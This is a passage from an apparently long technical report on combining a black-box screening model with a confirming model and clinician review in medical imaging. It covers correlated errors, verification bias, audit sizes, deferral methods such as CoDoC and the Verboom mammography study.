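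Covariance can also be negative. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of a coronavirus PCR test, which detects the virus itself, and an antibody test. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, by which time the virus may have gone, so the two tests tend to miss different people. Models that complemented each other like this would be ideal, but they could improve only a little on independent models, because the agreed misses could fall only from 0.45 to 0, whereas shared errors can raise them to 3.

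### A reviewer who misses some cases

The figures so far assume a perfect reviewer, but real reviewers are imperfect, as a later section describes. Suppose the clinician recognises 80% of the diseased patients among the disagreements, and the models' errors are independent. The serial design then finds 82.45 diseased patients through agreement and 11.64 through review, or about 94 in total. The parallel design finds about 96. A reviewer who recognised none of the diseased patients among the disagreements would have the same effect as a veto.

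If the same clinician instead reviewed every positive from the screening model and had to approve each one before it went forward, the clinic would find only about 78 patients. When both models flag someone, the clinician doesn't review the case, and so can't wrongly dismiss a patient but also can't catch the mistake for the 158 healthy people both models flag.

The figure of 94 is probably too high, because the clinician has to recognise the patients the confirming model missed, and those patients are likely to have fainter signs of disease than the average patient. If the clinician recognised 50% of them, the serial design would find about 90.

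### How often do readers fail on the same patients?

Analysts often assume that tests err independently, mostly for convenience. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that this simplifies the mathematics, and that manufacturers typically do not report how far their tests depend on one another. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* says the assumption is reasonable only if the tests measure different biological features, such as a visible abnormality and a PCR result. Two models analyzing the same photograph do not meet that standard.

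When the same test is run twice, its errors can be far from independent. Fanshawe and colleagues examined repeat stool tests for bowel cancer in 1,309 patients with symptoms. The first test caught 9 of 10 cancers. If the errors were independent, referring anyone who tested positive at least once would have caught 99% of cancers. It caught 90%, because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. Ten cancers are far too few to estimate the rate precisely, but false alarms also overlapped among the 1,299 people without cancer. In that group, the same referral rule had a specificity of 86.4%, compared with the 81.1% expected if errors were independent.

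Separately developed systems can still make the same errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Other theorists had already proposed that even programs with different designs fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

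In medicine, the best counts of shared errors compare a model with a person. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 women who had cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. Software and radiologists both found 205 of these later cancers on the mammogram, the software alone found 66, the radiologists alone found 38, and neither found 145. If the software and the radiologists had missed cancers independently, both would have missed about 85. The software caught 84% of the cancers the radiologists had found and 31% of those they had missed.

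The covariance in that study works out at about 60% of its upper limit. The same proportion in the worked example would give about 2 agreed misses rather than 0.45, so the value of 0.02 used above is pessimistic but plausible. Some of the 145 cancers may have been invisible on any mammogram, and changing the readers would not help find those. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a similar overlap between software as first reader and people as second readers. The software had missed 32 of the 45 cancers that the human readers missed.

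Two models may share more errors than a model and a person do. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which different language models' errors were more like each other than like physicians' errors. If this holds for images, double-reading studies will tend to underestimate how many errors two models share.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI systems from different companies, most of them general-purpose assistants, on 32 real cases, nearly all with medical images. All seven failed the same 11 cases. If the systems failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict about 6 shared failures. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. Sharma and colleagues chose cases they expected such systems to fail, so routine screening would produce far fewer shared failures, but the result suggests that buying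 from a different vendor is not enough to prevent them.

Better models may still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on questions both models got wrong, nearly all pairs gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The tendency was stronger for more accurate models and for models from the same company. However, the tests were not medical, and when a test has only two possible results, two wrong models always agree. The study is therefore evidence that models share causes of error, but it doesn't measure how often a screening pair would miss the same patient.

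Clinics can also make two readers less independent by letting one see the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from a trial in which a language model and a clinician each listed possible diagnoses. When the model answered after the clinician, it reproduced all the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A confirming model should therefore not receive the screening model's result.

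### Equally accurate models that contradict each other

Models also disagree for reasons unrelated to the patient. Several models can fit the same data about equally well but give different results for individual people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained models on five kinds of medical image: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each kind, they trained four network designs 50 times each. The 50 copies of a design had the same training data and settings, and differed only in the random starting values of the network's last layer. All but two of the 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best model in their group.

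The models still gave different results for individual images. In the most stable group, which classified blood cells, at least one of the 50 models disagreed with the others on 1.2% of images. In the least stable group, which read breast ultrasounds, this happened on half of the images. The ultrasound models had only 546 training images, which probably explains much of the gap. When the models disagree about a patient's image, the diagnosis depends on which random numbers the developers used.

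Lockfisch and colleagues then tried deferring unstable cases to a human expert. They formed groups of two, five or ten models, and a group gave a result only if all its models agreed. The results that groups gave were correct more often than those of single models, and two groups usually agreed with each other more often than two single models did. For one network design on abdominal CT scans, agreement rose from 95.9% between single models to 97.5% between groups of ten. But for two of the four designs on breast ultrasound, groups of ten agreed with each other less often than single models did. Larger groups also deferred more cases. The researchers did not test how human experts would judge the deferred cases.

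Requiring all the models to agree could not catch errors that they all made. This was clearest for chest X-rays, where the models consistently misclassified some images however large the group was.

Lockfisch and colleagues cite a rule that suggests how many errors two models can share. When networks differ only in the randomness of their training, two of them disagree about as often as each is wrong, provided that their combined confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose each gives a yes-or-no result and is wrong on about 10% of patients. They then disagree on about 10%, and exactly one of them is wrong in each disagreement. So each is wrong alone on about 5%, and both are wrong together on another 5%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Comparing the two models would therefore miss about half of each model's errors. An interpretable model with a different design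 or different inputs should share fewer errors with the black-box model, but how many fewer has to be measured.

Multiplicity also affects how many cases go to review. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) defines ambiguity as the share of people whose estimated risk would change by at least a chosen amount under some other model that performs nearly as well. If a clinic referred all such people to a clinician, it would refer that share of its patients. A related measure, discrepancy, is the largest share of people whose estimates would change if the clinic replaced its model with any single competing model. In one of the paper's illustrations, two models give the same yes-or-no result for every person, yet one puts a particular person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%. A system that compares only yes-or-no results would miss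 that conflict.

Some researchers treat such disagreements as a defect to remove. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) repeatedly take the two models that disagree most, check on held-out data which of them does worse where they disagree, and correct that model. This makes sense for a clinic that wants one consistent answer, but in a two-model design it would remove the disagreements that warn of possible errors. Haghighat and colleagues also acknowledge that models that share a bias do not disagree, so this procedure cannot find the bias.

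Another of their methods, which changes a recorded label when the models' average prediction strongly contradicts it, carries a particular risk in medicine. The label will often be wrong, but a patient whose cancer none of the models detects looks the same in the data. Relabelling that patient as healthy would train later models to miss the cancer too.

### Why reviewing only disagreements hides agreed errors

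If a clinic uses the record of its clinicians' decisions to measure how good its two models are, it will get the wrong answer, because the record shows whether the models were right only for patients whom somebody examined. This distortion is called verification bias.

In the serial design, the clinic learns who has the disease only among people the screening model flagged, so the model's measured sensitivity is always 100%, whatever its true value. The parallel design overestimates sensitivity by less, but the overestimate grows for both models as they share more misses. With independent errors and a perfect reviewer, the clinic learns of 99.55 of the 100 patients, and the screening model's 97% sensitivity is measured as 97.4%. With a covariance of 0.02, the clinic learns of only 97.55, and the measured sensitivity rises to 99.4%.

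Checking only the cases where two tests disagree misses the errors they share, which can make a test look more accurate than it is. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns against this with an example of 220 patients who each have a new test and an older, imperfect one. The tests disagree on 9 patients, and a definitive test shows that the new test was right about 8 of them. If investigators assume that the other 211 results are right, the new test appears to have caught 45 of 46 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 98%. But both tests were wrong about 7 of the 211, missing the disease in 6 patients and wrongly finding it in 1. The new test's true sensitivity was 44 out of 51, or 86%.

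Correcting the table this way can only raise the apparent agreement, because results can move only from disagreement to agreement. According to the guidance, even settling the disagreements by tossing a coin would make the tests appear to agree better. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that researchers typically advise against the practice.

The remedy in the FDA guidance is to apply the definitive test to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreed cases, then weight the results to account for the sampling. For example, if the clinic tests 1 in 10 agreed negatives, each miss it finds represents about ten misses among all the agreed negatives.

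### How many agreed cases must a clinic check?

Suppose a clinic audits a random sample of n people whom both models cleared and finds that none has the disease. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets this chance at 5% and solves for r to get the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with the result. For large samples, this rate is very close to 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for trials in which no patient suffered a suspected side effect.

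To rule out a miss rate above 1 in 1,000, a clinic needs to audit about 3,000 cases and find no misses. If it finds one, it needs to audit about 4,750 in total.

An audit of people whom both models clear can fail to find the cases both missed. In the worked example, with a covariance of 0.02, the parallel design has 2.45 agreed misses among about 7,289 people whom both models clear, or roughly 1 in 3,000. If a large programme had that rate, an audit of 3,000 such people would find one miss on average, and more than a third of such audits would find none. To rule out a rate that high, the clinic would need to audit about 9,000 people without finding a miss, which is more than the 7,289 that 10,000 screenings produce. Rates this low are realistic. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* pools studies of breast-screening software and reports misses in 0.02%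 to 0.12% of examinations, depending on the threshold. Ruling out a rate above 0.02% would take 15,000 cases without a miss.

Amoei and colleagues propose a different audit, which measures whether a clinician and a language model are wrong on the same cases more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Before using the model, the hospital records both readers' results on cases with known answers. In their example, the clinician is wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%, so both would be wrong on 0.71% if their errors were independent. In the audit, both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many. They suggest rejecting a pair whose shared errors exceed 1.2 times the independent rate, but applying such a limit requires a large number of cases. A pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

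Testing both models on patients already known to be ill is a much more efficient way to measure how often they miss the same cases. Among 1,000 diseased patients, the screening model in the worked example would miss 30. The confirming model would catch 25 or 26 of those if errors were independent, but only 5 or 6 with a covariance of 0.02, a difference that would be easy to detect. However, the test set must include the patients everyone finds difficult. In the study of breast cancer survivors, radiologists had missed 211 of the 454 cancers on the mammogram, and the researchers knew about those only because ultrasound, MRI or another examination had found them. A test set built from radiologists' mammogram reports alone would have left out those cancers and most of the evidence of shared misses.

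An audit in which a clinician rereads the image has the same problem, because the clinician may overlook the same faint lesion as the models. For rare or faint disease, the clinic has to wait and see who falls ill. It can do this for everyone it screened by linking its records to a cancer registry or to hospital diagnoses, which avoids the sampling problem. In a programme that screened 100,000 people at the rates in the example, linkage could reveal about 25 agreed misses if the covariance were 0.02 and about 5 if errors were independent. Fanshawe and colleagues used linked hospital records to identify the one cancer that both stool tests had missed.

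*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 breast cancers that were not found until a median of 239 days after a negative screen. Eight were lumps that could be felt, nine appeared on MRI scans of women at high risk, and one appeared by chance on a chest CT. The software had marked the right place on only 3 of the 18 original mammograms.

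Some cancers that appear after a negative screen were not missed, because they were too small to see at the time or had not yet developed. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* reports on 12 cancers that appeared after a negative screen in an Australian programme. Experts who re-examined the original mammograms without knowing the outcome judged that the radiologists had missed visible signs in 5 of them. The software had given all 5 its highest risk score, so referring disagreements to a clinician would have returned these mammograms for review.

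## How is it decided which cases a clinician reviews?

In the designs described so far, a clinician reviews a case when the two models return opposite results. A clinic could instead choose cases by comparing the models' probabilities, measuring how uncertain a single model is, or learning from past cases whether the clinician or the model is more likely to be right.

These rules select different patients for review. Suppose both models estimate every patient's probability of disease, and an estimate of 0.10 or more counts as positive. A clinician reviews a case under the gap rule when the two estimates differ by at least 0.25, and under the uncertainty rule when the screening model's estimate is between 0.05 and 0.50.

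| Screening model's estimate | Confirming model's estimate | Opposite results | Gap of at least 0.25 | Screening model uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.08 | Review | No review | Review |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | No review | Review | No review |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | No review | No review | Review |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | Review | Review | No review |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | No review | No review | No review |

The table has no column for a learned rule because its decisions depend on the clinic's past cases. None of the three rules would send the last patient to a clinician, even if the patient were ill.

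### Opposite results from two models

This rule needs only a positive or negative result from each model, so it works even with commercial software that reports nothing else. But which cases it selects depends on the thresholds. The first patient in the table gets a review because 0.12 and 0.08 fall on either side of 0.10, while the second does not because 0.85 and 0.15 are both above it.

Thresholds can also fail when software moves to a new hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at a second American hospital and in Vietnam. At the second American hospital, one network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. That network still ranked patients well, with an AUROC above 0.82. The AUROC is the chance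 that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a screening model's threshold failed like this in a serial design, almost no cases would reach the confirming model. In a parallel design, nearly every case the confirming model flagged would become a disagreement.

A clinic can refine the rule by using more than two models. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five networks to look for bleeding in the brain on CT scans, then counted how many agreed with a commercial system. All six models are black boxes, so the study did not test an interpretable check. The commercial system was wrong on 592 of 2,919 scans. At least one of the five networks contradicted it on 454 of those scans, and all five agreed with it on the other 138. The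 paper's counts imply that 117 of these 138 were bleeds that all six models missed.

If radiologists had reviewed every scan on which any network contradicted the commercial system, they would have read 1,302 scans, or 45% of the total, and 35% of those would have contained an error. But nearly half the patients had a bleed, far more than in screening. Fang and colleagues also estimated results at lower prevalence, with a stricter rule that sent a negative result to review only if all five networks contradicted it. At 5% prevalence, these reviews would have improved accuracy on negative results by only 0.41% in relative terms, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. The estimated gain assumes that the reviewing radiologist is always right.

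### A gap between two probabilities

Comparing the two models' probabilities requires both models to be calibrated. The tutorial *UQMIA* (2026) defines a model as calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. The clinic first adjusts each model's scores on past patients with known diagnoses until the model meets this definition. It then sends a new patient's case to a clinician if the two probabilities differ by more than a set limit. The clinic can choose the limit based on how many cases its clinicians can review. Without calibration, a model that doubled every risk would seem to disagree with an accurate one about every high-risk patient.

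The gap rule catches conflicts that yes-or-no results hide, but simple subtraction works poorly for screening because most people's risk is very low. Estimates of 0.1% and 2% differ by only 1.9 percentage points, although one is twenty times the other. Estimates of 40% and 60% differ by 20 points, yet both would normally lead to a referral. If the rule compares log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead, the first pair differs by 3.0 and the second by 0.8. There appears to be no published clinical test of either version with an interpretable confirming model.

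### Uncertainty in a single model

A clinic may not need a second model to find the doubtful cases. The simplest measure of a model's uncertainty is how close its predicted probability, p, is to 0.5. One common version is the entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0.5, about 0.29 when p is 0.05, and 0 when p is 0 or 1.

Other measures take more computation. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network many times, switching off a random part of it each time, and measures how much the results vary. A deep ensemble trains several copies of a network from different random starting values and measures how much their outputs differ. Whichever measure it uses, the clinic sets a limit using past cases, accepts the model's result for cases below it and sends the rest to a clinician.

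The extra computation seems to help little. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared many such measures on image classification, and one of the simplest, based directly on the network's output probabilities, did best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports much the same for six medical datasets. Ensembles made fewer errors than single networks but were not consistently better at signalling their errors. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026), the predicted probability's distance from 0.5 detected a chest X-ray model's errors with an AUROC of 0.74, and adding dropout raised this to 0.77.

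Sending uncertain cases to a physician can improve accuracy even when the physician is less accurate overall. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* describes a model for detecting signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome on chest X-rays. The model alone was right 84.7% of the time and physicians alone 80.8%. When the model read the X-rays first and physicians reviewed the cases it was uncertain about, accuracy was 86.9%, and the model could decide up to 79% of cases. The confidence intervals for 84.7% and 86.9% overlap widely, so the gain over the model alone may be due to chance.

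### The Dutch mammography study

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center applied uncertainty routing to breast screening in 2025. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), they used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women screened in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. The examinations included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 that appeared between screening rounds.

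The model finds suspicious regions in a mammogram, estimates the probability of cancer in each, and combines these into a score from 1 to 100. It also estimates its own uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above a limit, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. If it is below the limit, whether the woman is recalled depends only on the score.

*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the study, says the researchers tested eight measures of uncertainty. Some came from Monte Carlo dropout and others directly from the model's probability, and each used either the most suspicious region or all regions. The researchers set the uncertainty limits on half the data and tested them on the other half. Three measures let the AI decide some examinations without worsening screening results. The best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region.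 The table compares it with three alternatives, two of which the researchers had tuned to find about as many cancers as double reading.

| Strategy | Examinations read by radiologists | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women recalled per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 100% | 6.7 | 23.9 |
| Routing by uncertainty | 61.9% | 6.6 | 23.7 |
| Routing by cancer score only | 91.1% | Similar | Similar |
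| AI alone | 0% | Similar | 52.8 |

The AI decided the remaining 38.1% of examinations by itself. Of the women recalled under uncertainty routing, the AI would have recalled 19.0% without a radiologist. That is about 4.5 women per 1,000 examinations, so nearly all the AI's solo decisions were to clear someone. Verboom suggested that people might find the scheme more acceptable if radiologists also reviewed the AI's recalls. Reviewing so few extra cases would add very little work.

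The uncertainty measure separated reliable results from unreliable ones. The AI's AUROC was 0.96 on the examinations it classed as certain and 0.87 on the others. Cancer was about equally common in the two groups, so the measure was not simply picking out the most suspicious mammograms. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result.

The rule would have missed one cancer that screening had found. The AI gave that mammogram a score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, which was below the limit. One radiologist had seen nothing wrong, the other had suspected cancer, and arbitration had led to a recall. In two other cases, the AI alone would have missed a cancer, but the rule would have sent the mammograms to radiologists because their uncertainties were 0.86 and 0.98.

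All the data came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. The study was retrospective, so it could not show whether radiologists would read differently once the AI had removed more than a third of the examinations. In an interview with AJMC (2025), a managed-care journal, Verboom said the numbers would probably not be exactly the same in countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

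### Learning who is more likely to be right

Referring cases by the model's uncertainty alone ignores whether a clinician would do better. A scan that is hard for the model may also be hard for the radiologist. *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making* describes a simple correction for data in which several people have labelled each case. The correction subtracts human uncertainty from model uncertainty and refers the cases with the largest difference.

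Learning to defer goes further and trains the routing rule on records of who was right. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the standard definition. For a case x, the model gives the answer m(x), the human gives h(x), and a selector s(x) is 0 to use the model's answer or 1 to use the human's. Training looks for the selector, and often the model as well, that makes the fewest expected errors:

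errors = cases where s(x) = 0 and m(x) is wrong + cases where s(x) = 1 and h(x) is wrong

Developers can add a cost for each deferral, so that the system does not ask a person about everything.

CoDoC, which Google and DeepMind researchers developed, applies this idea to medical software that the hospital cannot alter. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023. CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the true outcome (such as a biopsy result) for each past case, but it never uses the image.

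CoDoC estimates how scores are distributed in four groups: patients with the disease whom the clinician caught, those the clinician missed, healthy people the clinician cleared, and healthy people the clinician wrongly flagged. The developers also choose a weight w for sensitivity, which leaves 1 − w for specificity. For each narrow band of scores, the benefit of deferring can then be written as follows:

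- If the AI's result is negative, the benefit is w × (share of all diseased patients who score in this band and whom the clinician catches) − (1 − w) × (share of all healthy people who score in this band and whom the clinician wrongly flags).
- If the AI's result is positive, the benefit is (1 − w) × (share of all healthy people who score in this band and whom the clinician clears) − w × (share of all diseased patients who score in this band and whom the clinician misses).

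CoDoC defers to the clinician wherever the benefit is positive. Suppose w is 0.5. In a band just below the AI's threshold, suppose the clinician would catch 1.5% of all diseased patients and wrongly flag 0.2% of healthy people. The benefit is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 percentage points, so CoDoC defers. In the lowest band, the clinician might catch 0.03% of diseased patients and wrongly flag 1.5% of healthy people. The benefit is then about −0.74 points, so the AI's negative result stands.

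An earlier method searched directly for a pair of scores and deferred cases that fell between them to a clinician. With few cancers to learn from, many pairs look equally good, so the choice is arbitrary. CoDoC smooths the four distributions first, which gives a single pair. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a small American dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning.

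### What CoDoC achieved on past cases

CoDoC's results all come from stored images and recorded decisions, and they involve a model and a person rather than two models. The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. It compared CoDoC with the NHS's double reading, including arbitration, which was also the process CoDoC deferred to.

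With one setting, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% and sensitivity from 67.6% to 68.3%. This would have meant about 200 fewer false positives. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction, although the rounded specificities imply about 20%. Human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

A different setting raised sensitivity to 71.0%, but specificity fell to 95.1%. In the paper, this specificity counted as no worse than double reading because the statistical test allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points. But in this group of women, the loss of one point would have meant about 250 more false alarms and about 14 more cancers detected.

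The tuberculosis results are more useful for understanding when deferral fails. Nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, had a chest X-ray and a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Radiologists and five commercial AI systems read the X-rays independently, and all five systems were more accurate than the radiologists. CoDoC still improved three of the five, raising their specificity by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points, but a radiologist had to read roughly one in three or four X-rays.

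CoDoC brought no gain for the other two, which were the most accurate. To find out why, the researchers let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the same cases they would test it on. Even with these advantages, it barely improved on the AI alone. Handing over to a radiologist would have helped in almost no range of scores, so no rule based on the score could have worked.

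The same limit applies to a two-model design. A clinician who settles disagreements can improve the results only if they are right more often than the screening model on those cases. A clinic cannot assume this as AI systems improve.

CoDoC can take scores from more than one model, so a clinic could in principle give it both the screening model's score and the confirming model's. CoDoC would then learn which combinations of scores a clinician should review, instead of treating every disagreement alike. But it would also need clinicians' decisions and true outcomes for patients on whom the models agreed, and a clinic that reviews only disagreements doesn't have that data.

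### Predicting disagreement in advance

Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023), in *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, propose predicting, before a radiologist looks at an X-ray, whether they will disagree with the AI. They would use this prediction to decide how prominently to display each of the AI's findings.

Their design has four parts: a diagnostic model, a model that predicts disagreement, a list of clinically serious findings, and a model that estimates whether the AI's result is trustworthy. If the system predicts disagreement on a serious finding, the radiologist must answer yes or no before submitting the report. If the finding is less serious, the radiologist sees it but doesn't have to respond. If the system predicts agreement, it automatically adds the AI's positive findings to the report and hides the negative ones. If the radiologist overrules a result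 the system rated trustworthy on a serious finding, the case goes to a second radiologist.

The researchers examined records of 9,775 patients from a Vietnamese hospital that used AI software for chest X-rays. They report an average disagreement rate of 6.5%, though the figures in their table of findings average 5.3%. A single radiologist labelled more than 99% of the X-rays while seeing the AI's findings, so the true rate for independent readers could be quite different.

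The researchers simulated the model that was supposed to predict disagreement instead of training one. They used random draws that detected 80% of disagreements and raised a false alarm on 3% of agreements. They measured the radiologist's workload as a points total based on their guesses about how long each action takes. With these detection and false-alarm rates, and a second reading for 5% of the disagreements on serious findings, the workload fell by 4.8%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it rose by 12%.

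The result is so sensitive to false alarms because disagreement is rare. Among 1,000 findings with a 6.5% disagreement rate, the predictor would correctly flag 52 disagreements. It would also wrongly flag 28 findings if its false-alarm rate were 3%, and about 94 if the rate were 10%. The study shows how accurate a predictor would need to be, but it doesn't show that such a predictor can be built.

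### Deferring with or without AI guidance

CoDoC chooses between the AI and a clinician who works without it. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) adds a third option, a clinician who can see the AI's output. It keeps all three because AI guidance helps radiologists on some cases and not on others.

The study tested the idea on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The task was to say which of 14 findings were present in each X-ray. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9% and radiologists with AI help 92.3%. When the learned rule had only the usual two options, the AI alone or a radiologist alone, it did no better than the AI alone. When it could also choose a radiologist with AI help, accuracy reached 97.5%, and 38.2% of decisions went to a radiologist.

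This is a large improvement, but the best rules used little or no information about the individual patient. One version reached 97.5% when its only input was the name of the finding. Such a rule treats every patient the same way, for example by always leaving an enlarged heart to the AI and always asking a radiologist about some other finding. That may be a sensible division of labour, but it cannot identify which patients have doubtful results. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists' answers, because different radiologists had read different X-rays. They found similar gains on two larger datasets, but in those tests they simulated the performance of both the AI and the guided radiologists.

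Pugnana and colleagues apply deferral to concept bottleneck models, so that a model can defer on a single finding. For instance, a retinopathy model could defer to an ophthalmologist only on whether new vessels are present, then work out the grade itself. Because the final step uses named findings, the model can also show which of them led it to defer on the diagnosis. Pugnana and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, everyday objects and birds, but not on medical images. When the penalty for deferring was very small, the system deferred every final answer in the artificial data to the human.

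### Is disagreement a better warning than uncertainty?

No study found so far directly tests whether disagreement with an interpretable model finds errors better than a single model's uncertainty does. This gap is serious because the screening model's uncertainty is very easy to measure. If uncertainty finds errors as well as disagreement does, the clinic has little reason to use a confirming model to decide which cases a clinician reviews.

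One test similar to the missing comparison uses the Trust Score. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) describes this score as the agreement between a classifier and a modified nearest-neighbour classifier. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a case according to the most similar known cases, which a person can inspect. The score is the patient's distance to the nearest group with a different diagnosis, divided by the distance to the group with the predicted diagnosis. A low score means that the patient looks more like someone with another diagnosis. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* tested the Trust Score among other measures and found that the network's plain confidence was hard to beat. But if the distances come from the network's own internal features, this is a weak test of independent disagreement.

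Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps improve error detection based on confidence. For each chest X-ray finding, they measured how concentrated the heatmap was on the chest rather than its surroundings, on the theory that a model is more likely to be wrong when it relies on the wrong part of the image. They added this measure to a confidence-based error detector set up at the original hospital, which improved the AUROC by no more than 0.011 at any of the three sites. For one network in Vietnam, the measure made the detector worse because the link between a plausible heatmap and a correct result was reversed there. In the same setting, 56.6% of the network's positive findings were wrong. Among the half with the highest confidence, 42.1% were wrong, compared with 50.3% among the half with the most concentrated heatmaps.

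These were post hoc explanations of the model under test, so the result is only weak evidence about a separate confirming model. Chapagai and colleagues point out that for some networks, the heatmap is just the model's score rearranged as a picture, so it adds no independent evidence. The same is true of interpretable models that average a map of local scores to get their result.

Agreement between repeated runs has also shown no clear advantage. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) reports on an AI agent that works through hospital cases and states its confidence in the diagnosis. The agent was wrong on 71 cases. Its stated confidence flagged 67 of them for review, and the other 4 were among the 269 cases left unflagged. A method that measures consistency across several runs left 3, 5 or 9 errors among its 269 most consistent cases, depending on the language model.

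In theory, disagreement between the models has one clear advantage over a model's own uncertainty as a way to choose cases for review. A model that has learned a shortcut can be highly confident and wrong, and no measure of its own uncertainty will then reveal the error. A confirming model that uses different information might reveal it, if that model is accurate enough.

A clinic could test this on records of past patients, keeping the number of reviews the same. In the serial example from the previous section, the two models agreed on 241 positive results, which went forward without review, and 158 of those people were healthy. The clinic could check what would have happened if the 241 people with the highest scores from the screening model had skipped review instead. If fewer than 158 of them were healthy, the screening model's own confidence would be a better guide than the models' agreement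 to which cases can skip review.

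## Has the complete design been tested?

No study found so far tests the complete design. To do so, a study would have to meet four conditions:

- A black-box model screens every patient, at a threshold set for high sensitivity.
- An inherently interpretable model checks the results.
- Clinicians review the cases on which the two models disagree.
- The researchers measure the outcome: at a minimum, the cases found and missed, the false alarms and the clinicians' workload.

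Many studies meet one or two of these. Djoumessi and colleagues had no separate screening model to check, and Baek and colleagues studied disagreements between software and a person. The studies below come closer, or appear to.

### Disagreement between two deep networks

The closest test of disagreement as a reason for review is *RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether disagreement with a second model reveals errors that the first model's uncertainty does not. However, the second model was also a black box.

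The first model was RETFound, a network pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images. The researchers trained it further to identify whether a photograph was abnormal and which of 24 diseases it showed. A second network with a different architecture, ConvNeXt-B, analyzed the same photographs. A result counted as unsafe if RETFound misclassified a photograph as normal or abnormal, or missed a disease that was present. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict which results were unsafe, first from RETFound's uncertainty alone and then from its uncertainty plus how much the two networks disagreed.

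They did this for two versions of RETFound, one of which they had trained less effectively. For the weaker version, adding disagreement raised the AUROC for detecting unsafe results from 0.790 to 0.848. For the stronger version, it rose only from 0.747 to 0.751, which could be due to chance. If the clinic could refer 20% of photographs, uncertainty alone would catch 37.1% of the stronger version's unsafe results, and uncertainty plus disagreement would catch 35.4%.

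The stronger version had 229 unsafe results among 640 photographs, and ConvNeXt-B was also wrong on 160 of those 229. Disagreement could therefore expose at most 69 of the errors, and RETFound's uncertainty already pointed to many of those.

The benefit seen with the weaker version of RETFound may not carry over when the confirming model is an interpretable one. ConvNeXt-B was more accurate than either version of RETFound, and disagreement helped only when the accuracy gap was wide. A clinic that had both networks would simply screen with ConvNeXt-B. An interpretable confirming model, by contrast, will often be less accurate than the screening model. It might still help if it used different information, but Sulman and colleagues gave both networks the same photographs.

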